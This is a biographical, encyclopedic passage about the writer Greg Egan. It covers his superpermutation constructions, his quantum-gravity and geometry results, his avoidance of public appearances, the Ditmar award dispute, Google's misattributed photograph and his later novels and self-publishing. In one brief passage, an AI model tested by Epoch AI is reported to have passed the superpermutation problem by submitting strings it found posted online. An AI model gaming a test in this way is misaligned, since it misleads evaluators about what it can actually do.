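One-symbol steps alone can't reach every ordering, because each moves the first symbol to the end, and after n of them the route is back where it started. With seven symbols, they divide the 5,040 orderings into 720 separate loops of seven. Egan needed a way to connect the loops using two-symbol steps without visiting any ordering twice. In 2013 Aaron Williams had solved a closely related problem in which the second kind of step swaps the first two symbols. Egan's two-symbol step is the same swap followed by moving those two symbols to the end, and he found that most of Williams's construction still worked.

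The construction produces two closed tours that together visit every ordering once. With seven symbols, the small tour has 30 orderings and the large one has 5,010. Of the 5,040 steps, 864 add two symbols to the string and the rest add one, for a total of 5,904. Egan then cuts a two-symbol step out of each tour and joins the tours with a one-symbol step, which saves three symbols and leaves 5,901. The string also has to begin with the seven symbols of the first ordering, so its length is 5,908, compared with 5,913 for the older method.

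For n symbols, the same count comes to

n! + (n−1)! + (n−2)! + (n−3)! + n − 3.

For six symbols this equals the older formula, but from seven onwards it is shorter by a growing amount. The last column below gives the best proven lower limit on the length, which may not be achievable.

| Symbols | Older method | Egan's construction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 873 | 873 | 867 |
| 7 | 5,913 | 5,908 | 5,884 |
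| 8 | 46,233 | 46,205 | 46,085 |
| 9 | 409,113 | 408,966 | 408,246 |
| 10 | 4,037,913 | 4,037,047 | 4,032,007 |

Egan (2018), in *Shorter superpermutations for n>=7*, announced the discovery to an online group on 19 October with a string of 5,909 symbols for n = 7. Less than an hour later he cut it to 5,908, after realising he had joined the two tours in a poor place. A few hours after that he reported a bug in the program that had written out the first strings. He did not yet have a formula, or a proof that the method would keep beating the older one. Houston noticed that the lengths so far fitted the expression above, and two days later Egan posted a proof that they always would. The proof relies on Williams's result that there are exactly two tours, and Egan said he was still rereading the section where Williams proves it.

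The lower bound comes from the message board 4chan, where somebody asked in September 2011 how many episodes a fan would have to watch to see the fourteen episodes of an anime series, *The Melancholy of Haruhi Suzumiya*, in every possible order. Within an hour, an anonymous poster answered with a proof that the number for n episodes was at least n! + (n−1)! + (n−2)! + n − 3, which is 93,884,313,611 for fourteen episodes. Quanta Magazine reports that the mathematician Nathaniel Johnston saw a copy within days and thought it plausible, but did not check it closely because he and others believed they already knew the exact answer. When Egan's result appeared, Johnston reminded people of the post, and Houston and Jay Pantone established that the proof was correct.

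The two formulas differ by only (n−3)!, so the anonymous poster and Egan had together confined the answer to a narrow range. *A lower bound on the length of the shortest superpattern* (Anonymous 4chan Poster, Albert and colleagues, 2018) sets out the poster's argument formally, mostly in Egan's notation. It also proves that any string shorter than the one Egan constructed must include at least one step that adds three or more symbols.

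Bogdan Coanda did so first. On 1 February 2019, under the name "Charlie Vane", he announced a string of 5,907 symbols for n = 7 in a comment on a YouTube video by Matt Parker, who makes popular films about mathematics. Houston then proposed starting from other kinds of kernel (an opening stretch of the route that includes three-symbol steps) and listed candidates. Egan adapted a search program based on Coanda's methods and required the rest of the route to share the kernel's symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities. On 27 February they had a string of 5,906 symbols. Egan announced the result in *Superpermutation of length 5906 for n=7* (2019), after a self-playing piano had performed the string at one of Parker's events.

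Egan kept searching. By 12 March he had tried 1,572,390 symmetrical kernels, of which only seven produced solutions, 83 in all. A further search, which might have shortened the string by one more symbol, had found nothing. The record of 5,906 symbols lasted until 17 August 2026, when Andrei Teodorescu posted a string of 5,905.

For eight symbols or more, Egan's construction gave the shortest known strings until July 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had accepted the problem into a collection of open mathematical questions on which it tests AI. To solve it, a model had to produce strings for eight, nine and ten symbols, each at least one symbol shorter than Egan's. Epoch AI's *Short Superpermutations over 8, 9, and 10* now lists the problem as solved. On 26 July Uku Raudvere posted a shorter string for eight symbols. The same day, William Echols posted shorter ones for nine and ten,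 which he had developed in an interactive session with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Epoch AI tested the same model the next day, it passed by submitting the posted strings, which it had found online. Epoch AI's page does not explain how Raudvere found the string for eight.

Members of the online group have suggested that the new strings may lead to a better formula for every n. The minimum length is still unknown for six or more symbols. *Superpermutation*, in the German science magazine Spektrum, reports that AI has made progress on the problem but that mathematicians still cannot say how many episodes the anime fan would have to watch.

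### Spin networks and simplices

Egan had done research with professional mathematicians long before 2018. In October 2001 he and Dan Christensen posted a paper on the Riemannian 10j symbols, and in August 2002 they posted another with Baez. The journal *Classical and Quantum Gravity* published both papers in 2002.

The symbols come from the Barrett–Crane model, an attempt at a quantum theory of gravity in which spacetime consists of four-dimensional relatives of the tetrahedron, called 4-simplices. Each has ten triangular faces, and a number called a spin fixes the area of each face. The 10j symbol takes the ten spins and gives an amplitude for that simplex. "Riemannian" means the model treats time as one more dimension of space, with the same plus sign that Egan later used in *Orthogonal*.

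The symbols were very slow to calculate. With elementary methods, the work grew as the ninth power of the typical spin, so doubling the spins made a calculation about 512 times longer. Christensen and Egan found an algorithm whose work grew as the fifth power, so doubling the spins made a calculation about 32 times longer. In the second paper, the three authors calculated what happens when the spins are large. Other researchers had shown that properly four-dimensional simplices contribute terms related to general relativity. The new calculations showed that the terms from simplices squashed flat are much larger than these, which was a difficulty for anyone hoping to recover ordinary gravity from the model. The three had numerical evidence rather than a proof, and the formulas they proposed to explain it were conjectures.

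The Egan conjecture is a statement in pure geometry. If one circle lies inside another, a triangle can fit between them, inside the large circle and around the small one, exactly when d² ≤ R(R − 2r), where R and r are the radii of the large and small circles and d is the distance between their centres. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 is right at this limit. The circle through its corners has radius 2.5, the circle touching its sides has radius 1, and their centres are √1.25 apart, so d² and R(R − 2r) both equal 1.25.

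Mathematicians already had a similar condition for a tetrahedron between two spheres. In 2014 Egan proposed one for any number of dimensions n, with a simplex in place of the triangle:

d² ≤ (R + (n−2)r)(R − nr).

In comments on Baez's blog, he proved that a suitable simplex exists whenever the inequality holds. He had not proved the converse, that the inequality must hold whenever such a simplex exists. Sergei Drozdov posted a proof of that in October 2023, so the conjecture is now a theorem.

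Wikipedia calls Egan a mathematician. He has not mentioned having a research degree, and on his home page he describes himself as "a science fiction writer and computer programmer". Still, the word is fair if it isn't taken to mean his profession, because he has proved new results, and specialists have checked them, used his notation and finished what he left open. His own description also fits the work rather well, since he usually started from somebody else's theorem or question, and much of what he added was an algorithm or a search that he programmed himself.

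## The later career and the refusal of public appearances

On his home page in September 2025, Egan asked readers not to request signed books, podcast appearances or attendance at conferences and conventions. He also did not want to give feedback on or endorse other people's fiction, their scientific theories or "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots". By August 2026 he had added interviews to the list. According to Egan, there are no photos of him on the web, and the pictures people find under his name show half a dozen other men.

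The addition of interviews is a change, because he had given many in writing since 1993, some of them long, and he reprints several on his site. He is also easy to reach, since the page explains how to work out his email address and lists his accounts on Twitter, Mastodon and Bluesky. He has commented on other people's blogs and, as with superpermutations, worked on mathematics in public with people he met online. Throughout, however, he has refused to appear in person or to supply a picture.

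Egan has explained why he stays away from conventions. In 1997 Farr suggested that Egan had once been as well known for avoiding them as for his writing, and asked whether he now had the last laugh. Egan doubted that more than a handful of people had ever cared. He said he was no more having the last laugh on fandom than on the Australian Football League, whose matches he had also never attended. He also told Farr that fandom is a social club, which suggests that he didn't mean his absence as a protest.

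In 2009 Conyers told Egan that people described him as a recluse, and asked why he valued his privacy so highly. Egan found this funny. He said he spent his long weekends mowing the lawn and visiting friends, while the people who called him a recluse spent theirs "dashing around a dreary hotel" trying to get photographed beside someone famous. This is a fair objection to the word, but it doesn't explain why he publishes no photographs of himself. Fancyclopedia 3, an online encyclopedia of fandom, still calls him "famously reclusive".

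### The Ditmar dispute

Egan's absence from conventions was already well known before his quarrel with Australian fandom. He had not always turned down its awards, and by 1995 he had won four Ditmars, for *Quarantine*, "Closer", *Permutation City* and "Cocoon".

The trouble began in 1996, according to the account Egan gave Conyers thirteen years later. The organising committee chose the rules each year, and that year's rules made *Distress* eligible because it had come out in Britain in December 1995. But nominations would close before the book reached Australian shops, so few Australian voters could have read it in time. Egan says he saw that this put him at a disadvantage, but he didn't much care and said nothing. Then a fan began publicly claiming that somebody had rigged the rules in Egan's favour, which he found "both bizarre and insulting".

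Egan withdrew the book and spent a few months trying to get Australian science fiction writers to agree on permanent rules for the fiction awards. By his account, the writers more or less agreed, but fandom told them to keep out of it because the Ditmars existed to give people "something to brawl over". He then lost all interest in Australian awards and fandom, and told Conyers that life was far more pleasant now that he and they were "entirely mutually irrelevant". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ditmar Award* entry lists Sean McMullen's *Mirrorsun Rising* as the 1996 winner.

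Egan doesn't name his accuser or the people who turned the writers down, and a detailed account from their side is hard to find. They might well describe the argument differently. The remark about brawling, in particular, sounds like something a fan could have said seriously or as a joke.

The voters continued to recognise Egan's work, nominating "Reasons to Be Cheerful" in 1998 and giving *Teranesia* the award for best novel in December 2000. In *Hugos*, a mailing list post, the Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick (2000) reported the result and thought it quite likely that Egan would decline, since he had been turning down Australian awards for some time. Broderick also joked that he himself had won the previous year's Hugo under the pseudonym Greg Egan.

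Two days later Egan did decline. In *Ditmars*, Egan (2000) posted a copy of his letter to the award's subcommittee. He wrote that in 1996 he had asked for his work no longer to be considered, in protest at the award's lack of permanent rules. He accepted that voters and organisers were entitled to ignore this request. He had heard that the award now had a set of rules, and called this "a very welcome development", but said his withdrawal was permanent.

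The letter mentions only the rules, while in 2009 he put more weight on the accusation and on the reply the writers got. The later account explains his conduct better. If the lack of rules had been his only grievance, he could have come back once they were introduced.

The only reply in the thread came from John Foyster in Adelaide, who was on fandom's side of the argument but shared the original complaint. Foyster wrote that the managers of that year's Swancon, the Perth convention whose subcommittee had handled the award, had "not been much interested in history, precedents, or rules". He warned Egan that his optimism about the new ones might be misplaced.

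Egan's refusal applied only to Australian awards. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database, he also declined the Aurealis Award for *Teranesia*, although a jury gives that award and it had no part in the 1996 quarrel. But he let Jeremy Byrne, one of his *Eidolon* interviewers, accept the 1999 Hugo for him in Melbourne. The database lists a later Aurealis Award for his collection *Oceanic* (2009) with no note that he refused it, so he may have softened his position a little.

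### Other people's photographs

In August 2012 Google was showing a short biography of Egan beside its search results with a photograph of Gregory K. Egan, a professor of engineering at Monash University. Nielsen Hayden (2012) wrote in *Google, the stupidity amplifier* that Egan had been trying to get the error corrected since 10 August. The picture disappeared on 14 August but was back ten days later.

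Patrick Nielsen Hayden believed that a Google employee had removed the photograph the first time, but Egan corrected him in the comments. An Italian science fiction blogger had posted the professor's picture as Egan's, and Google named that blog as its source. The image file was in the online album of a Spanish blogger, who had already removed the link from his own blog at Egan's request. The photograph disappeared from Google only when the Spanish blogger deleted the file. When it returned, Egan wrote, "I guess that's what they call 'machine learning'", because Google was now taking it directly from Monash University's website, where it was correctly labelled, and the error no longer came from a fan site.

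He asked readers to click a link marking the picture as wrong, and within a few hours the picture was gone again. He had also put decoys on his own site. They were labelled as photos of the science fiction writer Greg Egan, but anyone who looked at them would learn that no real ones exist. The decoys appeared in Google's image search, where they may have helped human readers, but the biography didn't use them.

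Other people in the discussion tried to work out why the mistake was so hard to correct. One pointed out that Google could rank photographs against each other but had no way to rank the absence of one. John Mark Ockerbloom added that it is easy to record in a database of facts about the web that a person has a portrait at a certain address, but much more awkward to record that no portrait exists. Software built on these databases treats a missing picture as a gap to fill. Mark Chu-Carroll, who had worked at Google, said that the company received tens of millions of requests a day, mostly spam, and that several separate systems could produce the same wrong link, so someone might fix one and leave the others running.

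These explanations suggest that Egan's refusal to publish a photograph made the error more likely, since a real photograph would probably have replaced the one of the professor. But he is hardly at fault for that. Nielsen Hayden answered that technical difficulty does not excuse spreading false information about people after they have told you it is false.

Egan set out his complaint in an essay on his website, which he has extended as new mistakes appeared. He blamed Google for putting his biography and the professor's face in one box, as though it had checked that they belonged together, but not for the fan sites that had used the professor's picture. The box looked more like an entry in a reference book than a page of links, where a search engine has to offer its best guesses and a reader can sort through them.

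The essay goes further and calls it laughable that Google's AI will ever make sense of information on the web. That prediction now looks wrong, since language models do this routinely, though they make errors. Egan (2025) posted an example of such an error on Mastodon. One of Google's AI answers stated that any function of a complex number that is differentiable everywhere and never zero must be constant. The exponential function e^z is a counterexample, because it is never zero and is not constant. The same answer then stated, correctly, that these functions can be written as e raised to another function, which contradicts its first claim. Egan wanted Google to turn the feature off and link to pages that people could judge for themselves.

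### *Schild's Ladder* and the detention centres

*Schild's Ladder* (2002) came out in the same year as his papers on quantum gravity and, like them, treats space as a network. In the novel, physicists have relied for twenty thousand years on one set of rules for how the network changes. A woman named Cass travels 370 light years to a research station to create a speck of vacuum that obeys different rules. She expects it to decay at once, but it is more stable than ordinary space and spreads at half the speed of light.

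Six hundred years later, the border is about three hundred light years out and has overtaken more than two thousand inhabited systems. People can outrun it, so they have time to argue about it. The Preservationists want to stop it, while the Yielders would rather learn to live on the other side because they think civilisation has grown stale. The new region is found to contain life far smaller than an atom. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction considers the book almost abstract compared with *Teranesia*.

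Egan then wrote little for about four years. He told Conyers that he was prompted to act when Australian troops boarded a freighter that had rescued asylum seekers from drowning, to make sure they could not claim asylum in Australia. It took him some time to find the groups in Perth that were already working on the issue. AustLit dates his involvement mainly to 2002–2006.

Australia was holding asylum seekers in detention centres in the outback while it decided their cases. Egan wrote to a few dozen of them, befriended them and visited them. They had been locked up for at least three or four years and had no idea when they would be released. Eventually the government reassessed all the long-term detainees and gave nearly all of them visas. Egan expected that this would have happened anyway, but thought it might have taken much longer if the public had kept quiet.

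He wrote "Lost Continent" as an allegory of all this, to vent some of his anger. It appeared in the anthology *The Starry Rift* in 2008, and the Encyclopedia calls it bitter. He said he had also learned from the work how badly a "civilised" government could behave, and had met people through it whose lives were very different from those of his other friends.

### The return

The Encyclopedia dates Egan's return to 2007, when *Asimov's* published "Dark Integers", a sequel to "Luminous". A novella, "Riding the Crocodile", had come out slightly earlier. His first novel in six years was *Incandescence* (2008). Its characters, who have roughly medieval technology, live in a habitat close to a black hole and must discover general relativity to survive.

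The plot fits an argument that Egan made to Blackford the following year. Any computer that can carry out certain basic operations can be programmed to do every calculation that any other computer can do. If he was willing to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac did, except keep up with events outside it. He suspected that minds were broadly similar to computers in this way, and that once a species had mastered abstract reasoning, it could understand anything that anyone else understood, given enough patience and "a very large notebook". The analogy doesn't prove this, and the need for patience matters especially to characters who face a disaster.

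*Zendegi* (2010) is set mostly in Iran. It begins in 2012, when a senior politician has a car accident while with a woman who is not his wife. Somebody photographs the scene with a phone, and a political upheaval follows. The novel is also about brain mapping and virtual reality. Egan read the *Shahnameh*, the Persian national epic, while preparing the novel, and he told Conyers that the book would have been very different if he hadn't. At the time, he thought *Zendegi* had replaced *Distress* as his favourite of his own novels.

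After the *Orthogonal* trilogy, in which he changed a minus sign in relativity to a plus, he made the opposite change in *Dichronauts* (2017). In ordinary geometry, someone who walks five steps forward and three to the right ends up √(5² + 3²), or nearly six, steps from the start. In the novel the distance is √(5² − 3²), or four, an example used in a children's rhyme at the front of the book. The minus sign also prevents light from travelling in some directions, so the surveyor Seth cannot see to his left or right. He relies on Theo, a leech-like creature that extends through his skull and senses what is on either side. Seth also cannot turn to face north. If he tries, his body stretches across the landscape, and turning as far as north-east is as impossible as reaching the speed of light.

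### Selling the books himself

London houses had published Egan's novels from *Quarantine* to *Incandescence*. For the later ones the Encyclopedia lists first editions from American publishers, and then from Egan himself:

| Year | Book | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | *Incandescence* | Gollancz |
| 2010 | *Zendegi* | Night Shade Books |
| 2011–2013 | *Orthogonal* (three novels) | Night Shade Books |
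| 2017 | *Dichronauts* | Night Shade Books |
| 2019 | *Perihelion Summer* | Tor.com |
| 2020 | *Instantiation* (stories) | Egan |
| 2021 | *The Book of All Skies* | Egan |
| 2023 | *Scale* | Egan |
| 2023 | *Sleep and the Soul* (stories) | Egan |
| 2023 | *Phoresis and Other Journeys* (novellas) | Egan |
| 2024 | *Morphotrophic* | Egan |

*eBooks* lists the electronic editions Egan publishes himself at US$3.99 each. They have no digital rights management, the software that restricts what a buyer can do with a file. He sells them through Amazon, Apple, Google, Kobo and other shops rather than directly. His own editions of his older books are usually available only in the United States, because other publishers sell theirs elsewhere. His edition of *Dichronauts*, however, is for readers outside the United States and Canada.

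The electronic editions of Egan's books from *Instantiation* onwards are on sale worldwide. Amazon sells paperbacks in most countries and hardbacks in fewer of them. It prints each copy when someone buys it, so Egan does not have to pay for a print run or store unsold books. He has not published his sales figures.

He still publishes in magazines. Most of the stories in *Instantiation* and *Sleep and the Soul* first appeared in magazines or anthologies. *Phoresis and Other Journeys* collects three novellas first published separately as limited-edition hardbacks. The new novels, such as *The Book of All Skies*, had not appeared elsewhere first. In that book, people walk through huge hoops set in the ground and come out under different constellations, and a museum conservator looks for a stolen manuscript left by a vanished civilisation.

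"Death and the Gorgon" (2024) is a crime story that satirises a group resembling effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good. It came first among novellas in the *Asimov's* readers' poll. "Vouch for Me" followed in *Analog* later in 2024. The newest story on Egan's home page in August 2026 was "Alpha Gal", dated May/June 2026.

"After Zero", from *Sleep and the Soul*, won the 2026 Seiun Award for best translated story. Members of the annual Japanese science fiction convention, held in Oita in July 2026, vote for the awards. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Seiun Awards 2026* (2026) lists five other nominees, including stories by Han Song and Sarah Pinsker. The award was Egan's ninth Seiun, after six for other stories and two for the novels *Distress* and *Diaspora*. He has not been a Hugo finalist since 2008, but he has won four of his nine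 Seiuns since then, the last three for stories collected in books he publishes himself.
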